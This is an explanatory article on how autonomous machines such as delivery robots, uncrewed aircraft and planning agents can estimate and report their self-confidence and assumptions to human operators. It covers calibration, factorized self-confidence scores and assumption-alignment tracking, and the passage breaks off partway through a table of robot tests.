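# How machines can report their self-confidence and assumptions to human operators

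## What is a machine's self-confidence, and why would an operator need to know it?

Machine self-confidence is a machine's estimate of its ability to carry out a task to a stated standard, given its uncertainties. Engineers build such estimates into robots, uncrewed aircraft and software agents so that the operator, the person who supervises the machine or delegates work to it, can decide when to let it act. The estimate is computed, and the word "confidence" does not imply that the machine has feelings. The confidence report consists of the estimate and anything shown with it on the operator's screen.

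Consider a dispatcher at a delivery company. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, work through a slightly comic version of the case. An autonomous truck must carry doughnuts across a road network while a motorcycle gang roams the same roads and steals the cargo if it catches the truck. Roadside sensors give partial evidence of where the gang is. The dispatcher has no detailed knowledge of the truck's software and cannot steer it. The only choice is to send it or call off the run. Suppose the screen reads "80% confident". From that figure alone the dispatcher cannot learn:

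- what counts as success. Arriving at all, arriving within half an hour and arriving with every doughnut intact are different standards, and the same truck on the same night could earn a different figure for each.
- which observations went into the figure (its information set) and how old they are. The sensors may have last picked up the gang an hour ago.
- what the software took for granted, for instance that the truck fits every road on the map, that rain does not degrade the sensors, or that the onboard processor will not overheat.
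- whether the route is a good one, or only the best that the planner could find in the time it had.
- whether the truck has ever made this trip, or one like it.
- how often earlier reports of 80% ended in a delivery.

### What the term covers

*Toward Transparent Communication of Machine Self-Confidence for Uncertain Decision-Making* (McGinley and Ahmed, 2020) defines machine self-confidence as an agent's "own perceived competency to execute tasks within desired parameters". This estimate has to account for uncertainty about the machine's surroundings and its own state, and for the limits of its ability to reason and act. The "desired parameters" are the competency standard, the level of performance against which someone compares the expected results. People other than the dispatcher may have their own standards. The bakery's owner may care about damaged doughnuts, and a city official about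 police tickets and complaints, so the same run can meet one standard and fail another.

Israelsen and colleagues add that competency depends on the setting as well as the software, so a usable statement of competency must describe the setting too. In their example, the statement that the truck can avoid the gang applies only over a distance of 80 km, with 200 kg of doughnuts aboard, at no more than 50 km/h, and with the roadside sensors between 0 and 30 °C.

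The figure need not be a probability, either. *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2018), a survey of ways to help people trust machines appropriately, describes a scale proposed by the engineer Matthew Aitken. The scale runs from −1 (no confidence in meeting the objectives) through 0 (total uncertainty) to 1 (complete confidence), so a reading of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance of success.

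We don't usually ask human drivers for such a number, because people are fairly good at judging one another. Someone who watches a colleague back a lorry neatly into a loading bay can guess a good deal about what else that colleague can drive. Israelsen and colleagues argue that this kind of judgement does not carry over to autonomous systems, which often succeed and fail in ways no person would. *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), a report from the U.S. Air Force's chief scientist, describes automation as brittle, meaning that it works well in the situations its designers foresaw and needs human help in the rest. Distance makes the judgement harder still. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* points out that supervisors of uncrewed aircraft may have to work from complex sensor and telemetry data about a platform they cannot see.

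### Four quantities that are not self-confidence

An image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, assigns a probability to each possible label, such as 0.99 for "motorcycle" and 0.01 for "bicycle". That probability applies to one picture, while self-confidence is about whether a task will be completed to standard. The two can move in opposite directions. For example, when the truck's camera software raises the probability that the shape ahead is a motorcycle to 99%, the chance of a safe delivery falls.

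Overall reliability is an average over past runs. A truck that completed 900 of last year's 1,000 deliveries has a reliability of 90%, but tonight's route may be far easier or harder than average. The U.S. Air Force report's central point about trust is that operators need an assessment of how well a system performs a particular task in a particular situation, in addition to its general record.

Israelsen and Ahmed treat trust as a psychological state in which a person, here the operator, willingly depends on another party after weighing that party's characteristics. A machine's reported confidence therefore doesn't determine how much the operator trusts it. What people say about their trust also doesn't reliably match what they do. In an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, cited in the survey, feedback about a system's performance tended to raise the trust that participants reported,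 but their behaviour did not change to match. Israelsen and Ahmed conclude that designers should try to influence what operators do with the machine, which an observer can measure, and treat reported trust with more caution.

The operator's self-confidence matters too. The U.S. Air Force report lists a person's perceived ability to do the task among the things that shape trust in automation. Williams's *Cognitive Modeling for Human-Automation Interaction* presents a computational model of human trust and self-confidence that an autonomous system could use to adapt its behaviour. Where manual control is possible, an operator who would bring the truck home 95% of the time by remote control has a reason to take over from a machine that reports 80%. An operator who would succeed only 60% of the time has no such reason, but may mistakenly think they do.

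### Calibration

A machine is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. Suppose the truck reports 80% confidence before each of 100 runs. If it arrives on about 80 of them, its reports were calibrated at that level. If it arrives on only 60, it was overconfident by 20 percentage points, and if it arrives on 95, it was underconfident by 15.

One failed run doesn't show that a forecast of 80% was wrong, because that forecast leaves a 20% chance of failure. Even twenty runs may be too few to judge the truck's forecasts. A perfectly calibrated truck would deliver on 13 or fewer of 20 such runs about 9% of the time, so a dispatcher who has counted 13 deliveries cannot yet tell whether the truck is overconfident or was unlucky.

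*A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) bases its model of a calibrated machine on an older engineering tool, the Kalman filter. This algorithm estimates something like a position from noisy measurements and also computes how large its own error is likely to be. Engineers compare those computed errors with the real ones, first in simulation and then against sensor data. If the two agree, they rely on the filter's error estimates from then on. Israelsen and Ahmed want a measure of confidence in whole tasks that can be checked and relied on in the same way. This is demanding, because the measure must reflect how well all the machine's models, data, assumptions and approximations fit the task.

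Calibration is also not enough to make a report useful. Suppose that in 100 nights the truck meets 80 easy ones, on which it delivers 95% of the time, and 20 hard ones, on which it delivers 20% of the time. That makes 76 deliveries plus 4, or 80 in all. Software that displays 80% every night is perfectly calibrated. So is software that displays 95% on the easy nights and 20% on the hard ones, but only this second version lets the dispatcher keep the truck at home on the right nights. (Statisticians call the ability to separate good prospects from bad ones discrimination.)

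McGinley and Ahmed describe a scoring rule for a task of this kind, in which a delivery earns 1 point, a capture loses 1, and declining to send the truck loses 0.25. With the constant figure, the dispatcher does best to send the truck every night and finishes with 80 − 20 = 60 points. With the varying figure, the dispatcher declines on the 20 hard nights and finishes with 76 − 4 − 5 = 67 points, losing 4 cargoes to the gang instead of 20.

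### Reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting the machine's output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. An operator who accepts wrong output over-relies on the machine, and one who rejects correct output under-relies on it. Israelsen and Ahmed call these errors misuse and disuse, after Parasuraman and Riley, and keep a third term, abuse, for deploying a machine where it does not belong. Okamura and Yamada note in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* that people often trust a system too much or too little when conditions change, and that both errors can seriously harm safety and efficiency. According to the U.S. Air Force report, people lose trust quickly after a system fails and regain it slowly, so one stolen cargo could lead a dispatcher to under-rely on the machine even though its forecast had allowed for the possibility of theft.

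Whether a dispatcher should send the truck at 80% confidence depends on the stakes. If *p* is the chance of delivery, sending the truck under McGinley and Ahmed's rule is worth *p* − (1 − *p*) points on average, and declining is worth −0.25. Sending is therefore better whenever *p* exceeds 37.5%, so the dispatcher should send the truck at 80%. If a capture lost 10 points instead of 1, the break-even chance would rise to about 89%, and the dispatcher should keep the truck at home at 80%. The confidence figure can inform the decision, but the dispatcher must also judge how bad a failure would be.

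The definition of appropriate reliance is hard to apply to forecasts. If the machine's reports are calibrated, about one in five of the runs it gives an 80% chance of success will fail. If reliance is judged by outcomes, a dispatcher who sent the truck every time over-relied on the machine in the runs that failed, even though each decision was sound on the evidence available at the time. Anyone who measures reliance has to choose whether to judge operators by results or by the odds they faced.

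### Before, during and after the task

An assessment made before departure is a forecast, and the operator uses it to decide whether to send the truck, wait or cancel. Israelsen and Ahmed intended the five components of their method mainly for this stage.

New evidence comes in during the run. If a road closes, the estimate for the rest of the trip might drop from 80% to 50%. The dispatcher's options have also changed by then, because the truck is already out among the motorcycles and calling it back carries its own risk. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) gives several reasons why a robot's abilities may differ from what its human partners expect: the platform degrades, the environment is uncertain, or the robot leaves the conditions under which its designers validated it. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*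 proposes using reassessment to decide where a robot should operate between full human control and full autonomy, giving it as much autonomy as its current competency supports. The engineering company Draper describes research suggesting that people more easily trust a robot that offers some self-assessment as it works, although easier trust is an improvement only if the assessment is accurate.

After the run, the outcome is known, and the remaining question is whether the hardware or software needs an upgrade. A successful delivery doesn't necessarily show that the truck is competent. Israelsen and colleagues point out that it could have been lucky, for instance because the gang's motorcycles broke down. An assessment at this stage therefore has to examine how the truck reached its destination as well as whether it did.

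### Where the idea came from

Israelsen and colleagues trace machine self-confidence to a 2015 paper by Andrew Hutchins, Mary Cummings and two co-authors, *Representing Autonomous Systems' Self-Confidence through Competency Boundaries*. A competency boundary is the limit beyond which a system no longer performs to standard. Hutchins and colleagues wanted operators to see an expert's judgement of how reliable the system was and how well it suited its current task. As Israelsen and Ahmed describe the method, experts had to assign confidence values in advance for every scenario the system could encounter. This lets an expert allow for weaknesses missing from the machine's own model, but nobody can list every scenario, and later researchers set out to compute the values automatically.

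In the same year the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a symposium on the subject. The eight papers listed in AAAI's *Self-Confidence in Autonomous Systems* proposed giving operators rather different information. Kaipa and colleagues, who worked on robots that pick parts out of bins, estimated how likely a robot's sensors were to find the part it needed. Another paper had software agents estimate their confidence in their understanding of language. A third proposed measuring confidence with an approximation of a "surprise index", which is based on how improbable the evidence is under the machine's model. Kuter and Miller looked for computational mechanisms to support confidence reports in general, while Kennedy, Sibley and Coyne addressed the self-confidence of autonomous systems in a military environment.

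On 31 January 2019 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a funding programme called Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML). DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) set the goal of machines that continuously assess their own performance as weather or lighting changes and report it in a form that human teammates can easily understand. Jiangying Zhou, the programme manager, wanted operators to be able to tell when to let a machine work alone, when to supervise it, and which machine to pick. The programme's page, *CAML*, lists what learning systems could not yet communicate: their strategies, how complete their training was for a given task, the factors that might influence their actions, and their likelihood of success under specific conditions. Of these, only the likelihood of success is a confidence figure. Military & Aerospace Electronics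 (2019) reported that the plans included demonstrations on military platforms.

The programme, now complete, funded some of the research described above, including McGinley and Ahmed's. Nisar Ahmed, who led the University of Colorado Boulder's part in it, explained the motive in the university's *Solving AI's (over)confidence problem* (2020). He said that people generally know whether they can do a task, but machines "aren't programmed like that."

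In Zhou's example, a passenger chooses between two self-driving cars at night in the rain. The first car tells people from inanimate objects with 90% accuracy and has done so more than 1,000 times. The second does it with 99% accuracy but has made fewer than 100 attempts. DARPA presented this as enough information for an informed choice, without naming the better car. If the second car made one mistake in 99 attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 94.5% to almost 100%, which is above the first car's 90%. The small number of attempts alone is therefore not a good reason to reject the second car. A better reason is that those attempts may not have included a flooded street or a child in a dark coat, and the passenger cannot find that out from either car's figures. Both accuracies also measure only how well the cars tell people from objects, but the passenger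 needs to know whether the car will get home safely.

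## How does a machine compute its confidence in a plan?

To plan a route, the delivery truck's software needs a model of the roads, the gang and the value of a delivery. Before departure, it can use the same model to simulate the trip and compare the results with the competency standard. Israelsen and colleagues base their method, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, on this idea and add checks on the planning software itself. The method is "factorized" because it divides confidence into several scores, or factors. It borrows the engineering principle that confidence in a design rises with its safety margin and falls with uncertainty about the conditions it will meet.

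### The delivery as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is a mathematical description of a task that requires a series of choices, where chance affects the result of each choice. It has four parts, which for the truck are:

- the states. A state records which junction the truck is at and which junction the gang is at. A network of 13 junctions has 13 × 13 = 169 such pairs.
- the actions. At each step the truck can go straight on, turn left, turn right, go back or stay where it is.
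- the transition model, which gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. In some of the paper's simulations, the truck reaches the junction it steered for 70% of the time and otherwise ends up at a different neighbouring one.
- the rewards. The truck earns 1,000 points for reaching its destination, loses 1,000 if the gang catches it, and loses 100 for every time step it spends on the road.

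The word "Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on what happened earlier. A gang that learned the truck's habits over several nights would break this assumption.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and a solver is an algorithm that looks for a good policy. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.95, a 1,000-point delivery ten steps away counts for about 599 points. One solver, value iteration, finds the best policy by repeatedly working through every state and action until its estimates barely change. That takes too long for large problems, so robots often use approximate solvers such as Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible futures a limited number of moves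 ahead from the present state.

Israelsen and colleagues assume in their calculations that the truck always has the gang's location, although the roadside sensors cannot guarantee this. They expect the same assessment methods to work, with few changes, when the truck has to estimate the location.

### Five factors

Each factor addresses a different part of the process that leads from the dispatcher's instructions to a delivery:

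- Alignment with user intent: did the software translate what the dispatcher wants into the right task and rewards?
- Model and data validity: does the model of the roads and the gang match reality well enough?
- Solver quality: is the planning method good enough for this task, given the model?
- Outcome assessment: if the truck follows its plan, how favourable are the likely results relative to the competency standard?
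- Past experience: what do earlier runs, by this truck or by others, imply about this one?

A change in the task should affect some factors but not others. For example, a tighter deadline should lower the outcome assessment, while giving the tree search more simulations should raise solver quality. Some changes have side effects. A model that divides time and space more finely should score better on validity, but the solver then needs more simulations to find an equally good plan, so solver quality may fall unless the truck gets more computing power.

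Israelsen and colleagues have worked out formulas only for outcome assessment and solver quality. In both cases they assume that the model and the dispatcher's instructions are correct, so a truck with a wrong map can compute an excellent score for a trip along a road that does not exist.

### Outcome assessment

The solver has already calculated the expected total reward of its policy, but Israelsen and colleagues give several reasons for the truck not to report it. The expected total is an average, so it doesn't show the spread of results, including the worst ones. Designers also set the rewards partly by adjusting them until the machine behaves as they want. Doubling every reward would double the expected total without changing the truck's behaviour, so a dispatcher who sees "expected reward: 240" can't tell whether that is good.

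They propose a separate calculation instead, which the truck carries out once it has a policy:

1. Simulate the trip many times under the policy and record the total reward of each run.
2. Choose a threshold, the lowest total that the evaluator would accept.
3. For each run above the threshold, calculate the excess. Add up the excesses and divide by the number of all runs. This is the upper partial moment, or UPM.
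4. For each run below the threshold, calculate the shortfall. Add up the shortfalls and again divide by the number of all runs. This is the lower partial moment, or LPM.
5. Divide UPM by LPM. A ratio above 1 means that the excesses outweigh the shortfalls.
6. Because the ratio can run to infinity, convert it to a scale from −1 to 1:

outcome assessment = (UPM − LPM) / (UPM + LPM)

In one of the paper's test cases, a machine has equal chances of ending with +25 or −5, and the threshold is 0. UPM is 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 and LPM is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. The ratio of UPM to LPM is 5, and the score is (12.5 − 2.5)/(12.5 + 2.5) = 10/15, or about 0.67.

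In this formula, UPM minus LPM equals the average result minus the threshold, and UPM plus LPM equals the average distance from the threshold in either direction. The score is therefore positive exactly when the average result is above the threshold, and it reaches 1 or −1 only when every simulated run falls on the same side.

In the truck example, with the rewards above, a threshold of 0 corresponds to a delivery that takes ten steps. Suppose that 60% of simulated runs deliver in four steps, for 600 points, and that in the other 40% the gang catches the truck after two steps, for −1,200. UPM is then 360 and LPM is 480, so the score is −0.14, even though most runs succeed. If the dispatcher would accept a delivery within 15 steps, the threshold drops to −500 and the same runs score 0.40.

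The score is not a probability of success, but a variant of the formula, the Omega ratio, comes closer. It divides the chance of landing above the threshold by the chance of landing below it, ignoring the size of the excess or shortfall. On the same −1 to 1 scale, an 80% chance of success gives 0.6, and the gamble between +25 and −5 gives 0. Israelsen and colleagues recommend this variant for tasks that either succeed or fail, and cite work on learning agents in which it produced well-calibrated forecasts. They prefer the original formula for other tasks because it also reflects how far the machine is likely to exceed the threshold or fall short of it.

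That preference has a drawback, because very different prospects can get the same score. A machine with a 99% chance of gaining 1 point and a 1% chance of losing 19.8 has a ratio of 5, as does a machine with a 1% chance of gaining 495 points and a 99% chance of losing 1. Both score 0.67, although the second almost always fails. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this kind of ambiguity and suggest using separate thresholds for gains and losses, or plotting the score against a range of thresholds.

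They also say that a policy the machine values more highly should ideally get a higher outcome score, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. A policy that always earns 1 point gets the maximum score of 1, while the gamble between +25 and −5 scores 0.67 even though it averages 10 points. This mismatch isn't necessarily a defect, since an operator who mainly wants to stay above the threshold may well prefer the first policy, but it matters to anyone who compares policies by this score.

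### The truck on three road networks

Israelsen and colleagues tried the formula on three road networks, using a threshold of 0, the best possible policy and 1,000 simulated runs for each. On the first network, the truck cannot reach its destination without meeting the gang, and the score is −1. The second gives the truck a better chance of escape, but few roads lead to the destination, so success depends on the gang moving the right way and confidence stays low. The third has several escape routes and several ways to the destination, and the score is much higher. The software and rewards were the same in all three tests, so the differences in score come from the roads and starting positions.

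In 10,000 simulated runs of another example, the gang caught the truck slightly more often than the truck got through, and the score was negative. Better planning could not have helped, because the policy was already optimal. The dispatcher could only wait for a better night, choose another route network or accept a lower standard.

The truck example also shows how much the score depends on the choice of rewards. The truck loses 100 points for every step on the road, so a truck that evades the gang for 20 steps and then delivers every doughnut ends with −1,000, about the same as a truck that the gang catches immediately. Israelsen and colleagues note that the score in this setup measures the truck's ability to reach its destination quickly and largely leaves out its ability to evade the gang.

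### From rewards to outcomes an operator can name

Generalized outcome assessment avoids this problem by scoring results such as delivery time or remaining battery charge directly. The designer sorts the possible results into classes and ranks them from worst to best. The operator then chooses the lowest acceptable class. If *z* is the rank of a result, *z*\* the lowest acceptable rank and *P*(*z*) the share of simulated runs with that result, then:

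upper moment = sum of (*z* − *z*\* + 1) × *P*(*z*) over all acceptable classes

lower moment = sum of (*z*\* − *z*) × *P*(*z*) over all unacceptable classes

As before, the final step divides the difference between the two moments by their sum. The added 1 means a run that only just meets the standard still counts in the machine's favour.

Conlon, Ahmed and colleagues applied this version to small aircraft that learn to fly. *Generalizing Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, 2022) first covered limited missions, such as holding an altitude or keeping a sensor on a single target zone. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* (2025) extends the work to a surveillance flight with six possible targets. The simulated aircraft has a 2.6-metre wingspan and must visit as many targets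 as it can in 60 seconds.

This aircraft's transition model, which predicts its motion, is a neural network trained on 40,000 one-minute simulated flights with random control inputs. The planner uses the model's predictions to compare sequences of actions, carries out the first action of the best sequence and plans again a second later. To assess the aircraft before a mission, the researchers simulated 25 flights in calm air and 25 in a steady wind of about 7 metres per second. They labelled scores above 0.5 "very good" and scores of −0.5 or lower "very bad".

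| Question | Calm air | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| Will it finish with at least 40% of its battery? | very good (average remaining: 52%) | very bad (average remaining: 27%) |
| Will it reach its first target within 20 seconds? | very good (average: 17 seconds) | very good (average: 16 seconds) |
| Will it visit at least three targets? | very good (average: 3) | even chance (average: 2.5) |
| Will it visit at least four targets? | very bad | very bad |

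The number of targets visited shows why the spread matters. In calm air the aircraft visited three targets on almost every simulated flight, so its score drops from 1 to −1 when the standard rises from three targets to four. In wind it visited between zero and four. The two averages differ by only half a target, but an operator who needs three targets is much more likely to get too few in wind.

The labels can also hide risk. In wind, some simulated flights reached a first target only in the last few seconds, yet the 20-second question gets the same "very good" as in calm air. The battery forecast for calm air has a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. If the results roughly follow a bell curve, the aircraft would miss the 40% standard on about three flights in ten, even though the study defines "very good" as a high certainty of success.

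The score also depends on how finely the designer divides the results. Suppose an aircraft finishes half its flights with 40% of its battery left and the other half with 30%, and the standard is 40%. With classes one percentage point wide, as the study used for battery levels, the upper moment is 0.5, the lower moment is 5, and the score is −0.82. With classes ten points wide, both moments are 0.5 and the score is 0. The label moves from "very bad" to the middle of the scale even though the forecast is the same. An operator who compares two machines by this score needs to know that their designers used the same classes.

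Simulating a set of flights took about 47 seconds on a laptop, and the scoring took less than a millisecond. That wait is acceptable before take-off, but it would use up most of a 60-second mission, and a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air while the simulations run. The study compared forecasts for the two winds with each other and left tests with real aircraft and human supervisors for later. It therefore shows that the score responds sensibly to wind, but not that the forecasts are calibrated.

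### Solver quality

A plan's outcome score can be poor because the task is hard or because the plan is bad. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2018) first derived a formula for solver quality in *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents*, where they compare these two causes with an athlete's situation. A very able athlete may be so far behind that winning is nearly impossible. A weak and naive athlete may expect to win, but that expectation is unreliable.

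Israelsen and colleagues assess a truck's own solver, the candidate, by comparing it with a trusted solver with more time, memory or processing power than the truck has. The trusted solver's plans stand in for the best possible plan, which the truck cannot compute. Before deployment, engineers run the trusted solver on many training tasks, simulate its policies and record the rewards. They then train a statistical model to predict the average and spread of those rewards from features of the task, such as the number of junctions. This idea comes from research on predicting how long an algorithm will take on a new problem. Before a real trip, the truck simulates its own policy and compares the resulting rewards with those the model predicts for the trusted solver.

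The comparison uses the Hellinger distance *H*, which measures how little two probability distributions overlap. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. If the candidate's rewards have mean μc and standard deviation σc, the trusted solver's have mean μt and standard deviation σt, and both follow bell curves, then:

*H*² = 1 − √[2σcσt / (σc² + σt²)] × exp[−(μc − μt)² / (4(σc² + σt²))]

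This distance has no sign, so it is the same whether the candidate is better or worse. It also doesn't account for the scale of the rewards. Two narrow distributions centred on 1 and 2 barely overlap, but the difference is trivial if rewards on other tasks range from −1,000 to 1,000. Israelsen and colleagues therefore calculate *f*, the gap between the two means divided by the range of rewards that the trusted solver earned in training. They multiply *H* by the square root of *f* and attach a sign. The result, *M*, should be positive when the candidate is better and negative when it is worse. A final formula converts *M* to a scale from 0 to 2, on which 1 means that the two solvers are equally good.

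### An error in the published formula

The formula in Israelsen and colleagues' 2025 paper has the wrong sign. It takes the sign from μt − μc, which is positive when the candidate earns less than the trusted solver. Such a candidate would then score above 1, although they write that a low score means a less competent machine. The 2018 paper has μc − μt, which gives the correct sign.

Both papers also print the last step as 2 / (1 + exp(−*M*/5)) and say that dividing by 5 makes the score level off when *M* is near 1 or −1. But this expression gives only 1.10 at *M* = 1 and 0.90 at *M* = −1. The score would stay between those values as long as the gap between the means was no larger than the trusted solver's whole range of rewards. Yet both papers report a test in which the scores run from almost 0 to almost 2. One of those scores is 0.667, for a reward range of 5. With division by 5, that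 score would require a gap between the means of at least 60, which is twelve times the range.

Multiplying by 5 resolves the conflict:

solver quality = 2 / (1 + exp(−5*M*))

This gives 1.99 at *M* = 1 and 0.01 at *M* = −1, which matches both the description and the reported spread of scores.

The difference matters to anyone who implements the method. Suppose the trusted solver averages 400 points and the candidate 100, both with a standard deviation of 300, and the trusted solver's rewards in training covered a range of 3,000. Then *H* is about 0.34, *f* is 0.1 and *M* is about −0.11. The corrected formula gives 0.74, which indicates that the candidate is noticeably worse. The formula as printed in 2025 gives 1.01, which would suggest that the candidate is very slightly better, even though it averages 300 points less. If the trusted solver's range were 300 instead of 3,000, the gap would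 equal the whole range, and the corrected score would fall to 0.31.

### What solver quality showed on the truck

Israelsen and colleagues varied how many moves ahead the truck's tree search looked. On a network of 13 junctions, the trusted solver searched nine moves ahead. Searches of six to ten moves did about as well, and searches of one to three moves did much worse. On a network of 45 junctions, where the trusted solver searched 25 moves ahead, only the searches of 22 and 28 moves came close. Searches of seven and ten moves did very poorly there, although similar depths had been enough on the small network, and the score reflected this drop. A solver's record on easy tasks therefore may not predict how well it will do on a larger one.

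Looking further ahead did not always help. On the large network, searching one move ahead scored 0.83, better than searching four to 19 moves ahead. The paper's tentative explanation is that a truck that looks a few moves ahead detects the danger and waits, losing points at every step, while a truck that looks only one move ahead keeps driving.

These two experiments simulated the trusted solver directly. Two others used the predictive model, trained on 341 randomly generated road networks, with a trusted search of eight moves. A search of three moves scored slightly better than the trusted one when the truck reached its intended junction only 25% of the time, and slightly worse when it did so 75% of the time. One plausible reason is that long plans help less when the truck rarely reaches its intended junction.

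A trusted solver is only a reference. Israelsen and colleagues wrote in 2018 that it could be optimal or "abysmal", and that it will probably perform very poorly on some tasks. A score of 1 against a bad reference means that the truck's plan is equally bad. The predictive model may also be wrong about a network unlike any in its training. Israelsen and colleagues recommend that the model estimate its own uncertainty, so that engineers know where to rely on it.

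The bell-curve assumption is another weakness. The truck usually either delivers or gets caught, so its rewards tend to form two separate clusters, which a mean and standard deviation describe poorly. The paper acknowledges that the assumption "can sometimes be a stretch" and offers a version of the Hellinger distance that compares full histograms.

### Why the other three factors are harder

Outcome assessment and solver quality both use policies and simulated rewards, which planning software already produces. The remaining factors, which Israelsen and Ahmed call "upstream", concern choices that people made earlier, such as which states to include and what to reward.

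Model and data validity is the most tractable of the three. The truck could keep a log of its states, actions and rewards and test statistically how well its model explains them. But a truck about to enter a new road network has no such log. It is also unclear how to design the test when the model is a neural network or a simulator without explicit transition probabilities. Another approach is to check individual assumptions while the machine works, which Israelsen and colleagues regard as complementary to theirs.

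Alignment with user intent has two parts, correctness and coverage. The rewards are correct if they rank actions and results as the dispatcher would. Existing methods can infer a person's preferences from behaviour, and the rewards could be compared with those preferences. Coverage is the extent to which the model contains everything the dispatcher cares about. If no state records damage to the doughnuts, adjusting the rewards for those states cannot make the truck protect them. Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique that measures coverage. Designing one would be difficult because infinitely many different models can describe the same task equally well, and all of them should get the same score.

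Past experience could supply facts that the model lacks. In the paper's example, high fuel prices lead the gang to give up a chase after a fixed number of steps, or to wait in ambush at places that are hard to escape from. The truck's designers did not foresee this, but another company's trucks may have already encountered this behavior. To turn such experience into a score, someone has to decide how much a bread delivery across town, or trouble that a different truck ran into, should count towards the forecast for the current trip.

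There is no settled way to combine the factors into one figure. Israelsen and colleagues suggest reporting either all of them side by side or only the lowest. Reporting the lowest needs care because the factors use different scales. Outcome assessment runs from −1 to 1, while solver quality runs from 0 to 2 and cannot exceed 1 when the trusted solver is optimal. If a designer subtracted 1 from solver quality to align the scales, a truck with a perfect plan would score 0 on solver quality in that case, and the lowest factor could never be positive. The factors also don't depend on one another equally, since an outcome score is only as good as the plan it was computed from, whereas solver quality doesn't depend on the outcome score.

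### Testing a plan by trying to break it

In their paper for the 2015 symposium, Ugur Kuter and Christopher Miller proposed measuring a plan's stability instead of relying on simulated rewards. According to a brief description by Israelsen and colleagues, the method applies to planners that break a task into smaller and smaller subtasks. One algorithm looks for contingencies that would defeat the plan, a technique known as counter-planning. A second then tries to repair the plan so that it avoids each threat. The easier the plan is to adapt, the more confidence the machine can have in it.

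For the truck, counter-planning might find that the route depends on a single bridge, which the gang could block. If the repair algorithm finds a second crossing, the threat matters less. An operator could learn from this which event would ruin the plan and whether the machine has an alternative, neither of which an outcome score shows. But the method depends heavily on fixed knowledge of the task and its surroundings, so it suits only well-understood settings. For example, the software will not find the threat of a flooded bridge if its knowledge does not include the fact that bridges can flood.

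Kuter and Miller later wrote *Towards Self-Confidence in Autonomous Systems* (2016) with Nicholas Sweet and Nisar Ahmed, reviewing the approaches then available. Israelsen and Ahmed describe these early methods as ad hoc and built for niche applications, and present their own five factors as a more general replacement.

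## How can a machine check whether its assumptions still hold?

A forecast made before departure depends on assumptions that may stop being true on the road. Suppose the delivery truck leaves with a good outcome score, and then mud covers its camera or a flood closes a bridge. The score on the dispatcher's screen stays the same until the software recalculates it, and recalculating with the old map gives much the same score. The truck needs a way to detect that the model behind the score no longer matches actual conditions.

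Researchers have tried two main approaches. One is to write a separate check for each assumption. The other is to compare the model's predictions with what the machine observes, without working out which assumption is at fault.

### Checking assumptions one by one

Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, took the first approach. Their method, assumption-alignment tracking, has three phases:

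1. Designers list what the robot's decision-making algorithms take for granted and write a small program, an alignment checker, for each assumption. They also write progress checkers, which measure how the task is going, for instance by the robot's average speed.
2. While the robot works, it runs the checkers repeatedly and turns their results into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, for each moment.
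3. A statistical model compares the current feature vector with those from past runs and adjusts the planner's estimate of how long the task will take. The robot then compares the adjusted estimate with the competency standard.

One test robot moves through a simulated maze using a map of which squares are walls. Its planner assumes the map is right. At each step, an obstacle sensor reports which of the four neighbouring squares are open, and a checker compares the report with the map. If the map shows an open square where the sensor reports a wall, the checker records a violation.

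Checkers can also be wrong. If the sensor misreports each neighbouring square 1% of the time, it gets at least one of the four wrong on about 4% of steps, even when the map is perfect. The method therefore smooths the results over time. Each new feature value is 0.7 times the latest result plus 0.3 times the previous value. If a checker outputs 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the value after a single false alarm is 0.7, then 0.21, then 0.06, while during a lasting violation it stays close to 1.

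Progress checkers are useful because designers will overlook some assumptions and cannot easily check others. A robot that is behind schedule probably has a problem, even if no alignment checker has found it.

### From checks to a forecast

The planner can already estimate how long the rest of the task will take if all its assumptions hold. Assumption-alignment tracking multiplies that estimate by a correction factor, η:

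predicted total time = time elapsed + planned time remaining × η

The robot estimates η using *k*-nearest neighbours, searching its records for the moments whose feature vectors most resemble the present one. For each of those moments, it divides the time it still needed by the time the planner had predicted it would need. Each ratio is one estimate of η, and closer matches get more weight.

For example, suppose a robot must finish within 220 seconds. It has used 60, and the planner estimates another 80. The five most similar past moments, which for simplicity count equally, had η values of 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.0. Multiplying the 80 seconds by each value and adding the 60 already used gives predicted totals of 140, 156, 180, 260 and 300 seconds. Three of the five are within the limit, so the robot reports a 60% chance of success.

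How much a violated assumption changes the forecast therefore depends on what happened in past runs when it was violated. If the robot finished on time in past runs with a slightly dark camera image, another slightly dark image will barely change the forecast.

### Tests on three robots

Cao and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots and a real one:

| Robot | Task | What the researchers varied | Training | Test |
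|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, continuous navigation | Drive to a charger within 60 to 300 seconds, depending on the layout | Camera noise and distortion, wheel speed, sideways drift | 82 runs in two layouts | 82 runs in two other layouts |
| Simulated, grid maze | Reach a goal within a limited number of steps and collisions | Differences between the maze and the robot's model of it | Models with at most one difference, 50 runs each | Models with two differences, 50 runs each |
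| Real Sawyer robot arm | Arrange nine blocks on a table within 300 seconds | Camera settings such as hue and brightness | 30 runs | 30 runs |

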